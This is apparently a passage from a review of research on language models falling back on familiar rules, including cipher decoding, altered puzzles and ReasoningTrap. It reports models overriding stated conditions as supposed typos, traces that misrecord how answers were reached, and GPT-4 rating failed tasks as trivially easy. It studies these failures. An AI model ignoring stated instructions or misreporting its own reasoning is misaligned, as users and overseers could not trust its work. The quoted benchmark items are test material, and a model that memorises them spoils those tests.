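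To estimate how common each shift is, the researchers searched a large public collection of web text for phrases such as "rot-13" and "Caesar cipher", then checked the results by hand. GPT-4 did well only on the three most common shifts. A shift of 13 was about 60 times as common as a shift of 2 and over 100 times as common as a shift of 12. These counts are rough because they cover mentions of a cipher, not encoded messages, and GPT-4's training text may have a different mix of shifts. That could be why GPT-4 did better at shifts of 1 and 3 than at 13, the most common. Still, the counts measure frequency more directly than the comparison of common and rare number bases in the previous section.

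McCoy and colleagues regard the results of Wu and colleagues as a special case of their own findings. In their view, rare tasks are harder for a model even when no default exists. For example, when they asked GPT-4 to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, it was correct 33% of the time. When they asked it to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it was never correct. If they are right, lack of practice can be enough to explain why a model fails at a rare rule.

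### What GPT-4 wrote instead

The wrong answers support that reading. In one published example, the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" is encoded with a shift of 12. Decoding it with a shift of 13 would give a string starting "Vdkk, hs vzr". GPT-4 instead answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

At a shift of 10, GPT-4 often produced well-known sayings, including the start of Hamlet's soliloquy and a version of the quick brown fox sentence. Its answers were on average 68.4 single-character edits away from the correct sentence, compared with 3.4 at a shift of 13. At a shift of 2, words about ciphers from the instructions appeared in its answers, such as "decryption" in place of "decision".

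GPT-4 failed almost completely at 22 of the 25 shifts. In the published errors, it fell back on familiar text, with no sign that it was using a familiar shift. Decoding a message with the wrong shift gives gibberish, so a fluent English sentence can't be the result of applying a shift of 13 out of habit.

This pull also affects decoding when the shift is the familiar one. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of word sequences that the researchers had made improbable by replacing and shuffling words. The researchers then changed one word in each ordinary sentence to test whether they could predict the specific wrong answer as well as the failure. In "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", for example, GPT-4 replaced "owl" with "own". Both GPT models produced the expected word more often than the one in the message. McCoy and colleagues think people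 would probably make the same kind of correction, and it would be helpful in a message with typing errors.

Prompts that asked for written steps greatly improved decoding, but models still did best at a shift of 13 and did better on common sentences. One trace from the chat version of GPT-4 shows that a model can state the rule correctly and still misapply it. The message used a shift of 10 and began with "Dryco", which decodes to "Those". GPT-4 correctly wrote that each letter should move back ten places, but then decoded the five letters as A, i, m, w and e, of which only the e is right.

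The four wrong letters correspond to shifts of 3, 9, 12 and 6, so no single familiar shift explains them. The answer began with "After", so it didn't follow from the letters either. Further on, it contained "understand the" and "this simple", which were in the message, although GPT-4 had written no steps for them. When the researchers asked how difficult the question had been on a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-4 answered 1. It gave the same rating all fifteen times they asked this after a wrong answer, across three tasks.

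### Words, numbers and asterisks

Prabhakar and colleagues studied the written steps systematically in 2024. They used seven-letter strings, so each problem had seven steps, and sorted the strings into five groups by the probability that an older model, GPT-2, assigned them. The most probable group included words such as "mariner" and "shrines", and the least probable included nonsense such as "xcbrouw". They tested GPT-4 on 100 strings from each group at every shift from 1 to 25.

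Each prompt described the cipher and included one solved example. The researchers varied what the example looked like:

| Solved example in the prompt | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Encoded and decoded word only | Zero at most shifts |
| One line for each letter, such as "f -> s" | 32% on average |
| Each letter turned into a number, shifted by arithmetic and turned back | Higher than with letters alone, still highest at 13 |
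| A list of numbers in place of the word, shifted by arithmetic | Nearly perfect |

The last version works like a comprehension check. GPT-4 could move a number back by any amount and wrap around at 26, so it could handle both the idea of a shift and the arithmetic. It had trouble when the problem involved letters and words. The number prompt supplies the formula, which makes it easier than the plain letter prompt, but the third version supplies the same formula and the position of each letter, and GPT-4 still made mistakes and did best at a shift of 13.

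The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, here whether GPT-4 decoded a word correctly. In outline it was

correct ~ log P(encoded word) + log P(decoded word) + frequency of the shift + n + min(n, 26 − n),

where n is the shift. Four of the five quantities had a clear effect, with the probability of the encoded word as the exception. GPT-4 did better when the answer was a common word, when the shift was a common one, and when the route through the alphabet was short. Prabhakar and colleagues concluded that probability, memory and error-prone reasoning all contributed. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and the largest Llama 3.1 model showed similar patterns.

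They also tested whether GPT-4's final answer depended on writing out the decoded letters. They told it to follow the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, revealing the letters only in the final answer. In one version, they first showed the example with its letters visible, then repeated it with asterisks, and asked GPT-4 to think of each letter without writing it down.

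Accuracy fell to about the same level as with the prompt that had no steps. Many of the answers were words such as "encryption" and "decoded", which echo the instructions much as the wrong answers in the 2023 study did. Leaving room for seven steps did not help without the letters, so GPT-4 was using the written letters to reach its answers. This is evidence that a trace can be part of the computation.

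### Right answers after wrong steps

If the final answer depended only on the written letters, it would always be those letters joined together. Prabhakar and colleagues checked this for shifts of 4 and 13, using the most and least probable strings. In their table, the steps count as right only if all seven letters are right. Each row covers 100 strings:

| Strings | Shift | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps wrong, answer wrong |
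|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Common | 13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Nonsense | 4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Nonsense | 13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

For common words at a shift of 13, GPT-4 gave 70 right answers, but 55 of them followed steps that contained an error. Only 16 of the 100 traces had no errors. At a shift of 4, it gave 53 right answers for common words, 34 of them after steps with an error.

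These are answer–trace mismatches, and they were frequent. For 56 of the 100 common words at shift 13, either the steps or the answer was right, but not both, so the two can't have matched. The true number may be higher, because a wrong answer can also differ from the wrong steps before it.

The usefulness of checking the steps therefore depended on the text and the shift. When the steps contained a mistake, the answer was still right in 55 of 84 cases for common words at shift 13, but in only 1 of 79 for nonsense strings at shift 4. When the steps had no mistakes, the answer was right in 15 of 16 cases for the common words, but in only 7 of 21 for the nonsense strings.

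A trace counted as wrong may still have most of its letters right. If errors on each letter were independent, a rate of 16 error-free traces in 100 would mean that GPT-4 got about 77% of letters right, or five or six in a typical word. A common word with one or two wrong letters is often easy to recognise. In an example from Prabhakar and colleagues, the steps produce S, T, A and Z, but a model might answer STAY because it is a real word. That answer corrects an error in the steps if the message did say STAY, but introduces one if the message said STAZ.

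The table fits this account. At shift 4, GPT-4's steps were free of errors in 26 traces for common words and 21 for nonsense strings, and at shift 13 in 16 traces for each. The answers differed much more. GPT-4 got 53 common words and 8 nonsense strings right at shift 4, and 70 common words and 26 nonsense strings right at shift 13. So the preference for real words had most of its effect in the last line, after GPT-4 had written the letters. Changing STAZ to STAY is not reversion, though, because no familiar shift would turn the coded message into STAY.

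In three of the table's four rows, the answers were more accurate than the joined-up steps would have been, by a wide margin for common words. The answers were less accurate only for nonsense strings at shift 4. Prabhakar and colleagues, however, write that answers were generally less accurate than the joined-up steps would have been. Their description may fit other shifts better.

### Two paths to an answer

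Correcting the spelling can't explain everything in the table. The common words were the same at both shifts, yet GPT-4 recovered from faulty steps 55 times at shift 13 and 34 times at shift 4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that at shift 13 it had two ways to reach the answer. It could use the letters it had just written or go straight from the coded word to the decoded one, which it may have learned to do from the many examples of rot-13 in its training text. The final answer would then reflect both, so the direct method could make up for a mistake in the steps. At shift 4, the direct method may have been weak or absent.

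The nonsense strings are better evidence for this than the common words. Nobody can guess "xcbrouw" from six of its letters, because any other letter would make equally good nonsense. Yet after faulty steps, GPT-4 gave the right nonsense string 19 times out of 84 at shift 13 and once out of 79 at shift 4. The missing information must have come from the coded message, which was still in the prompt.

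This can be true even though the asterisk test suggests that GPT-4 needed the written letters, because the answer may draw on two imperfect sources. The letters would supply much of the answer, and the direct path (or knowledge of real words) would correct some of them. The trace would then contribute to the answer but be an incomplete record of where the answer came from.

The evidence is indirect because Prabhakar and colleagues inferred the second path from patterns of right and wrong answers. They didn't examine GPT-4's internals, though later researchers have done this with other models. The counts also come from a single run of 100 strings per row, and they don't include the number of wrong letters in each faulty trace. This matters because recovery would be easier if the traces at shift 13 tended to contain smaller mistakes.

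Familiarity may have helped with the steps as well. If GPT-4 moved through the alphabet one place at a time, seven letters would take 28 moves at shift 4 and 91 at shift 13. At shift 4, 26 traces in 100 were free of errors, which implies about a 4.7% chance of a slip per move if that chance was the same for every move. At that rate, only about one trace in 100 would be error-free at shift 13, but GPT-4 produced 16. The assumption is crude, but the gap is large enough to suggest that GPT-4 didn't count through all 13 places and may have already known that n goes with a.

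### Did the wrong letters follow a shift of 13?

The peak at 13 shows that familiarity helps when the task calls for the familiar rule. These results don't yet show reversion, because at a shift of 13 the stated rule and the default rule are the same. Reversion could only show up at other shifts, as wrong answers made up of the letters that a shift of 13 would give.

Prabhakar and colleagues examined which shifts GPT-4's written letters corresponded to when the stated shift was 20, 21, 22 or 23. In each case, the shifts peaked at the stated value and at 26 minus that value. When the stated shift was 20, for example, many letters had moved back 6 places instead of 20. The researchers describe no cluster at 13.

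They attribute the second peak to confusion about direction. The short way to decode a shift of 20 is to go forward 6 places, and GPT-4 seems to have found the 6 but sometimes gone backward. A trace with this mistake is a failed attempt to apply the stated rule.

At a stated shift of 23, the second peak falls at 3, which is also Caesar's shift. That peak alone could come from shifting in the wrong direction or from falling back on the best-known textbook cipher. Shifting in the wrong direction is the better explanation because it also accounts for the peaks at 6, 5 and 4 for the other three shifts.

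The four shifts they chose are also some way from 13. GPT-4 might revert to 13 more readily when the required shift is close to it, such as 12 or 14, but the published analysis doesn't cover those shifts and so doesn't show whether it ever did.

The confusion of direction also makes the peak at 13 harder to interpret. Shifting 13 places forward gives the same letter as shifting 13 places back, so reversing the direction, which spoils an answer at any other shift, is harmless at this one. None of the five quantities in the regression measures this advantage, so part of the effect estimated for the shift's frequency may come from it. But the advantage at 13 can't fully explain the effect of familiar shifts, because GPT-4 did well at 1 and 3 and badly at 2 in the 2023 study, and direction matters at all three.

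Another test came close to setting a familiar shift against an unfamiliar one. The researchers described the cipher as a shift of 13 but used a solved example with a shift of 14. GPT-4 did about as well as it did with a correct example, even when they filled the example's steps with random letters. They concluded that the example mainly supplied a format for the steps.

That may be so, but the mismatched prompt described a shift of 13, which was also the shift GPT-4 tended to use. It could have been following the stated rule or falling back on its usual one. A prompt that described a shift of 14 and gave an example with 13 would have distinguished between these explanations.

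### Reasoning models

OpenAI trained its model o1 by reinforcement learning to work through a chain of thought before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the 2023 tests on a preview version of o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. On the cipher task, o1 did much better than GPT-4 but was still less accurate when the right answer was unlikely text. It decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable, compared with 51% and 13% for GPT-4.

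They also compared the common shift of 13 with the rare shift of 12. With less probable sentences, o1 was more accurate at 13 than at 12. With ordinary sentences, it did about equally well at both, but its scores were so close to the maximum that a difference could have been missed.

OpenAI didn't let users see o1's chain of thought, but it reported how many tokens the chain contained. McCoy and colleagues found that o1 used more tokens for improbable sentences than for probable ones, and far more at the rare shift of 12 than at 13, even where accuracy was nearly the same. o1 could have used the extra tokens to count carefully, to check its work repeatedly, or to try 13 first and then correct it, and these can't be distinguished from the token count alone. The researchers could only speculate about whether the preference for common text affected how o1 wrote each step, as with GPT-4, or how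 it chose between lines of reasoning.

Accuracy on common words has since risen further. *STRATEGY-INDUCT* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reused the common words from Prabhakar and colleagues' study, with 25 words at each of the 25 shifts. GPT-4o averaged 79.5% when given a short task description and asked to reason step by step. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored between 93.6% and 98.4%, depending on its effort setting.

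Chen and colleagues also had models write their own instructions for the task. For the larger conventional models, these helped most at the less common shifts, possibly because they included a reminder to wrap around at the end of the alphabet. At a shift of 10, GPT-4o often put the letters s and t in the wrong positions, an ordinary slip rather than a sign of another shift. The study used only common words and scored only the answers, so it leaves out the cases in which GPT-4 had most often written correct steps but not followed them in its answer. *GardenBench* (2026), a set of daily tests, does target such cases. Some of its hidden words contain a deliberate spelling error, and a model fails if it returns the correct spelling.

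*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reported much lower scores on longer texts, which averaged 134 characters. On rot-13, o1 decoded 59.9% of the texts perfectly and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 decoded 73.3%. These figures measure something different, because the prompt gave three solved examples from which the model had to work out the cipher, so it had no stated rule to depart from.

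But models often replaced a word with a synonym, an error that is hard to make by decoding letters, since synonyms are spelled differently. When the researchers added noise to 40 of the most predictable texts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 59.2% to 25.1%.

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, returned to stated shifts and compared real words with nonsense. GPT-4o wrote out the letter changes when decoding, and these are its scores on 25 texts of each kind:

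| Texts | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Nonsense | 28% | 40% | 32% |

Caesar's shift was the easiest with real words but not with nonsense. This suggests that GPT-4o had partly learned which coded strings stand for which English words under that shift. With 25 texts in each cell, though, the differences between the nonsense scores may be noise. To check for confusion of direction, Musawi and Lu also accepted answers that had shifted the whole text the wrong way. No score changed, so none of the errors came from shifting the whole text the wrong way.

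They found traces with correct steps and a wrong answer in both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They asked R1 five times to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3, which gives "udnler coptzh". Its intermediate steps could be correct, but all five answers were wrong. Four had two neighbouring letters swapped, as in "udnelr coptzh", and the other had one wrong letter. The shift was a familiar one, and both the correct and the wrong answers were nonsense, so neither a habitual shift nor a preference for real words explains the errors. They look like copying mistakes, so a mismatch between steps and answer isn't by itself evidence of a second path.

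Researchers could read R1's reasoning, unlike o1's, so they were not limited to counting tokens. When R1 decoded a nonsense message, it got the right answer, but its reasoning repeatedly treated that answer as a possible mistake because it made no sense in English. The reasoning of Alibaba's QwQ-32B did the same, and the model often ran out of tokens before reaching a final answer.

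## 2025: Reasoning models that argue the stated condition away

DeepSeek-R1 could decode a nonsense message correctly and then treat the result as a possible mistake because it wasn't English. Reasoning models can also treat the question itself as mistaken. ReasoningTrap, a May 2025 test set, includes a puzzle about rabbits that are "permanently infertile". These rabbits can't multiply, but one model treated them as the rabbits in the Fibonacci puzzle, whose numbers grow as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5. Another puzzle resembles the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, but is labelled as not being the Tower of Hanoi. A model dismissed that label as a typo.

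### Adding a condition to a familiar problem

ReasoningTrap has 84 mathematics items and 80 puzzles. The mathematics items come from the AIME, an American school competition, and MATH500, a widely used set of competition problems. The researchers had GPT-4o mini write five variants of each problem, adding unusual conditions that should change the method and the answer. OpenAI's o3-mini then solved each variant and checked that it was consistent, solvable and different from the original. After further filtering, 34 AIME items and 50 MATH500 items remained.

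One item asks for the smallest value of x⁴ + 4y² + 4z⁴, where x, y and z are positive and xyz = 2, and adds the condition that x = 1. The right answer is about 20.05. A solver who ignored the added condition would get 16, so the answer helps show whether a solver used it.

The puzzles are well-known puzzles changed to be trivial. In one, a car arrives at a partly full garage with infinitely many spaces. In the famous version, a hotel is full and every guest must move to another room, but here the attendant can just point to an empty space.

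### Two ways to score a trace

The researchers used two measures. The contamination ratio is the share of a trace that resembles the usual solution more than the solution to the changed problem. A program compares the text of each paragraph with both solutions:

contamination ratio = (paragraphs closer to the usual solution) / (all paragraphs).

If four paragraphs out of ten are closer to the usual solution, the ratio is 0.4.

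The other measure, p-pass@1, is accuracy among the responses that seem to show an understanding of the question. GPT-4o mini reads the first 15 paragraphs of a trace and judges whether they contain steps like those in the correct solution. Let u be 1 for a response that passes this check and 0 for one that fails, and let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

p-pass@1 = Σ(u × c) / Σu,

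with both sums taken over all responses. Ordinary accuracy, or pass@1, is Σc divided by the number of responses. Suppose that five out of ten responses pass the check, and that three of those five are correct, along with one of the other five. Then p-pass@1 is 3/5, or 60%, while pass@1 is 4/10, or 40%.

The choice of measure can change which model looks better. On the puzzles, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B had a higher p-pass@1 than the reasoning model QwQ-32B (40.9% to 39.1%). But QwQ-32B had a higher pass@1 (38.4% to 30.2%), because 98% of its responses passed the comprehension check, compared with 73% of Qwen2.5-32B's.

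### Accuracy with and without thinking

The table gives p-pass@1 in percent. Each row compares a conventional model with a reasoning model, or the same model with its thinking mode off and on.

| Models | Puzzles | AIME items | MATH500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, off → on | 74.2 → 38.5 | 46.2 → 24.1 | 55.5 → 27.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, off → on | 74.3 → 38.3 | 45.1 → 33.3 | 50.5 → 34.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off → on | 80.0 → 65.9 | 57.8 → 57.0 | 41.5 → 40.4 |
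| Gemini 2.5 Flash, off → on | 70.1 → 69.4 | 58.6 → 50.5 | 56.6 → 56.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 66.2 → 51.7 | 54.7 → 49.1 | 60.7 → 48.6 |
| ChatGPT-4o → o3-mini | 63.6 → 59.3 | 38.3 → 36.9 | 42.9 → 49.6 |
| ChatGPT-4o → o4-mini | 63.6 → 56.4 | 38.3 → 31.3 | 42.9 → 39.1 |

The two Qwen3 models lost about half their accuracy on the puzzles with thinking turned on. Yet both passed the comprehension check more often in that mode, and the larger model's pass rate rose from 86% to 97%. If the check is sound, their traces usually began with the correct reading of the puzzle and later departed from it.

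Thinking made almost no difference to Gemini on the puzzles and MATH500 items, or to Claude on either set of mathematics items. The margins of error are three to five points for the puzzles and up to eight for the AIME items, so several of the smaller gaps may be noise. The figures for o4-mini are the same as those the researchers list for its lowest effort setting. At medium effort, it scored 42.0% on the AIME items and 51.8% on the MATH500 items, beating ChatGPT-4o on both.

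The results show that thinking can do a great deal of harm on these tasks, but not that it generally does.

### What a reader of the trace would see

The researchers sorted the faulty reasoning into three patterns based on how the model handled the question. We can also consider how each pattern would look to a reader.

*Input Distrust* is an announced override in which the model treats the question as containing a typo, a mistranslation or some other error, and drops the condition. The trace about the Tower of Hanoi label is an example.

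In *Interpretation Overload*, the model tries out several readings of a plain question instead of accepting the obvious one. If it settles on a reading and states it in the trace, this too is an announced override. But the researchers also describe traces in which the model drifts from one reading to another. It might give the correct reading near the top and use a different one further down, without noting the change.

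In *Partial Instruction Attention*, the model uses only part of the instructions, usually the last or most striking part. This can produce a silent reversion:

> *This trace is invented.* We start with one pair of infertile rabbits. Each month's total is the sum of the two before it: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. So there are 8 pairs in the sixth month.

The word "infertile" appears in the trace but has no effect on the sum.

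People make mistakes in their questions, and a rabbit puzzle without any births looks like a mistake. The researchers accept that suspecting an error is not wrong in itself. A model that flags a possible typo and answers both versions would serve most users well. Suspicion becomes a problem when the condition is deliberate and the model answers only its own corrected version.

### Weaknesses in the measures

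Text similarity can't distinguish reversion from legitimate reasoning that includes the usual solution. A trace might add in base 9 by converting to decimal and back, or describe the usual solution in order to reject it. Either would raise the contamination ratio because some paragraphs would resemble the usual solution. A silent reversion could still have a low ratio if a single default step determined the answer and the other paragraphs followed the changed problem.

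The comprehension check is also uncertain, because it relies on one model's judgement of the opening paragraphs. o4-mini's published percentages on the puzzles correspond to 378 correct responses out of 1,280. In 91 of those 378, the judge model had decided that o4-mini did not understand the question. Some of the 91 may have been correct by luck, but the judge probably missed real understanding in others.

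OpenAI doesn't release the full reasoning of o3-mini and o4-mini, so the judge may have seen only a short answer. That could explain why o4-mini passed the check 40% of the time, while ChatGPT-4o, an older type of model that writes its steps openly, passed 89% of the time.

The mathematics scores have a more basic problem. The study's appendix prints six of the mathematics items in full, and three of them have faulty answers:

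- One asks for every real x that satisfies (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The answer key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so 3 is the only solution.
- Another asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi), where the letters are different whole numbers from 1 to 9 and the first six are consecutive. The worked solution arrives at 1/36. But (1×5×6 − 2×3×4)/(7×8×9) is 6/504, or 1/84, which is smaller.
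- The third asks for the least value of a + b when b can be any number above 1, so there is no least value.

A model that reasoned carefully would lose marks on such items. Six examples are too few to estimate how many of the 84 are faulty, but they are a reason to give more weight to the puzzles, where the intended answers are mostly obvious.

Finally, p-pass@1 doesn't show how many of the wrong answers were answers to the original problem.

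### Other altered puzzles

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, came closer to counting reversions. They made 97 well-known puzzles trivial with a small edit to each. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The chameleons can never all become the same colour. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and turn maroon.

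Human annotators then checked the written solutions for material from the original puzzle. The last three columns of the table are counts out of 97, and two of them are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Originals correct | Edited versions correct | Wrong answers on edited versions | Of these, with material from the original | Of these, nearly the whole original solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
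| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 80 | 73 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 78 | 63 | 31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 50 | 37 | 14 |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 39 | 32 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 36 | 30 | 20 |

Most of the wrong answers contained something from the original puzzle. The two reasoning models in this count, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made fewer mistakes than the others, but more than half of their mistakes repeated the original solution almost entirely. Malek and colleagues call this "delirium". They excluded o3, which did best on the edited versions at 74.2%, and R1 because both often gave only an answer.

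Some of these solutions are hard to classify as either announced or silent. One puzzle is about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate. The original question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first is always at least as likely, because it includes the second. The edited version includes the fact that she is active in the movement, and the question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the movement. o1 described "the classic form" of the question, explained the rule about combined events and answered "bank teller". This solution is hard to classify because it named the familiar puzzle but never mentioned that the 
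question was different.

A faulty solution can also reach the right answer, and a test that scored only answers would miss the fault. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 worked through the kind of remainder argument that solves the original, found that it no longer ruled out all the chameleons becoming one colour, and answered "yes". But the absence of that obstacle doesn't prove that the answer is yes. In its trace, o1 never mentioned pairing off the purple and yellow chameleons, which would prove it.

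The failure rates are higher than a random set of edits would have produced, because the instructions told puzzle writers to check that large models got the edited version wrong, and to try again if the models got it right. Malek and colleagues also rewrote 64 of the edited puzzles in new settings with the same logic, such as football fans in place of chameleons. All nine models they tested did better on the rewritten versions. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, and o3 from 75% to 80%. Malek and colleagues took this as evidence that the familiar wording caused the failures. But they kept a rewritten puzzle only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. Selecting the edited puzzles for failure and the rewritten ones for success would produce some of the gap even if the wording had no effect.

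The reasoning models again did better in *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025). On 149 variants of 25 puzzles, o3 answered 59.7% correctly and GPT-4o 29.5%. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved three that o3 missed. However, o3 is also newer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking.

Switching thinking on and off in the same model is a fairer test. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) did this with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 brainteasers that have an obvious but wrong answer. For example, someone whose boat needs repair asks whether to walk or sail to a nearby repair dock. Thinking raised overall accuracy by about three points in both models. For Opus 4.6, it raised accuracy by 20 points on questions that exploit stereotyped assumptions but lowered it by 20 on questions that depend on the scope of a word. Each category has only five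 questions, so one question could account for either change.

These brainteasers require a model to resist a habitual answer, though they don't alter a stated rule. Together with the ReasoningTrap pairs, they suggest that the harm from thinking depends on the model and its training. The harm was severe in Qwen3, slight or absent in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and not visible overall in the two models from 2026.

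Reasoning can also make models worse at following plainer instructions. *When Thinking Fails* reports that step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on two instruction-following tests across more than 20 models, partly because the models neglected simple constraints. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Li and colleagues found that models better at mathematical reasoning often followed users' directions less well. These results concern a wider problem than reversion, because a model can miss an instruction without falling back on a default.

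### The pull of a first guess

One possible reason for this doubt is that a model has a likely answer before it begins to reason. To find that answer, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, skipped the thinking phase and made the model answer immediately. They did this 64 times per question, then let the model reason normally and measured how far the immediate answers were from the final one.

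The tasks included counting letters, logic problems and AIME problems. In the main results for three reasoning models, traces were 21% to 43% longer for the half of the questions with the larger disagreement. The models took about equally long to reach their first reasoned answer in both halves, and the extra length came afterwards, when they went back over that answer. This counts against the possibility that harder questions simply produced both bad guesses and longer traces.

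Dang and colleagues then deleted the question from the prompt as soon as a distilled version of R1 had reached its first answer. They measured the effect as

r = (L − L′) / (L − P),

where L is the normal length of the trace, L′ is its length with the question deleted, and P is the position of the first answer. On AIME 2024, the average trace shrank from 10,796 to 7,706 tokens, with the first answer at 5,023, so r = 3,090/5,773, or about 54%. Across the tasks the reduction was 31% to 53%, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. They conclude that looking back at the question revives the first guess and sets off more checking. Deleting the question also leaves the model with nothing to check its answer against, though, which could shorten the trace by itself.

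The tasks in this study did not involve changed rules. If its explanation carries over to tasks that do, the model's first guess would often be the default answer, and a model that had correctly applied the stated rule would keep treating its result as a likely error. That would fit the extra tokens o1 used on rare ciphers. It would also explain how a trace could start with the right reading and end with an explicit decision to override it. Deleting the question would be a risky remedy in changed-rule tasks because it would also delete the stated rule.

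### When nobody states the rule

In a related experiment, reported in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave eight models records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games without stating the rules, and asked the models to work them out. Some rules were ordinary and others were invented, such as a chess piece that moves any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally.

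Most models identified more than 90% of the ordinary rules. On one invented chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, while the reasoning models from the same companies scored below 25%. GPT-4o judged whether each proposed rule matched the real one.

The prompt stated no rule for the model to override, and the errors were mostly of kinds other than falling back on familiar rules. The researchers classified 1,109 failures by R1 in chess. In 526 of them, the model applied arithmetic where it didn't belong, for instance by treating pieces as numbers. In another 247 it generalised from too few moves, and in 191 it made up a rule that the record didn't support. Generalising too quickly might sometimes have led the model to a standard chess rule, but the classification doesn't record whether it did.

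Jin and colleagues explain the failures with a model of reasoning as the repeated correction of a guess. If e is the difference between the guess and the truth, then after step k

e_k = (1 − γ_k α_k) e_{k−1} − γ_k ε_k.

Here γ is how far the guess moves at that step, α is how well the step addresses the remaining error, and ε is random error. A misguided step has a negative α and makes the error larger. They argue that the expected error first falls and then rises as steps are added, so that there is an ideal length. The equation alone doesn't imply this, because if γ and the average behaviour of α and ε stay the same at every step, the expected squared error moves in only one direction. The equation can therefore describe how the error from a bad step carries into later ones, but it gives no general reason to expect longer reasoning to become worse.

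### Remedies and what they cost

If a model argues itself out of the stated condition, limiting its reasoning might help. ReasoningTrap tested this on Qwen3-32B by cutting off the model's thinking after a set number of tokens and making it answer. A separate test added one of three hints, telling the model that the problem contained no typos and that it should follow the instructions as written. The table gives p-pass@1 in percent on the changed items and on the original problems.

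| Setting | Changed AIME | Original AIME | Changed MATH500 | Original MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added limit or hint | 33.3 | 75.4 | 34.6 | 88.0 |
| Thinking cut off at 2,000 tokens | 53.7 | 31.1 | 51.3 | 68.7 |
| Cut off at 10,000 (AIME) or 6,000 (MATH500) | 39.8 | 57.6 | 40.8 | 82.5 |
| Most effective hint | 45.3 | 81.4 | 46.9 | 88.8 |

The tightest limit helped most on the changed items but cut accuracy on the original AIME problems by more than half, so anyone using it would need to know in advance which problems had an unusual condition. Less thinking also did not help every model, since o4-mini did worse on the changed items at low effort than at medium or high.

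The hints seem to offer a better trade-off. The most effective one raised scores by about 12 points on both sets of changed items with no loss on the originals, and the other two raised them by three to eight points. The researchers emphasise that the model still fell back on familiar reasoning despite the hints, and the scores, which stayed below 50%, support this. Such hints also tell the model to follow the wording of a question that does contain a typo, a drawback the table doesn't measure.

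Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried similar instructions on their altered puzzles, telling five open models not to use outside knowledge or make assumptions about missing information. Accuracy rose by 5 to 10 points, but the best of the five, a Qwen model, still got only 56.4% right.

For the hidden game rules, Jin and colleagues combined a fixed reasoning template, worked examples that avoided arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens. Accuracy on several invented rules in chess and dice rose by 20 to 40%, though the combination did not always beat the best of the three used alone. With the template, the model had to propose a rule and then test it on new cases, so the gain may have come from better checking rather than less thinking.

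Training is a more permanent remedy, but a model trained on a narrow set of examples can learn the wrong thing. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) asked models to accept a premise and combine it with facts learned in training. One premise was that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, and the question was whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. When the premise contradicted ordinary knowledge, as this one does, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with thinking both scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

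The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 160 examples with written explanations. When the premise only added a new fact, accuracy rose to about 90%, compared with 60% to 75% for the models without this training. When the premise contradicted what the model had learned, accuracy barely improved. Some of the difficulty may come from the standard prompt, which included the instruction to "feel free to extrapolate beyond the given context". This could be read as permission to use real-world knowledge about rain.

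To see what such training teaches, Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on a network of invented facts and then fine-tuned them on changed premises. The models soon learned to repeat a name from the premise. This gives the correct answer, Italy, to "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" But it gives a wrong answer if the premise is instead that New York is in Canada, because the Eiffel Tower would still be in France. The small models never did well on irrelevant premises like this one, although these made up a third of the fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning also lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a pretrained language model, on questions with irrelevant premises.

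This is the opposite of reversion, since the model follows the prompt even where it is irrelevant to the question. When the researchers instead mixed the changed premises into the small models' original training, accuracy approached 100% on all three kinds of question, including those with irrelevant premises.

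## 2025 to 2026: Evidence from inside the model

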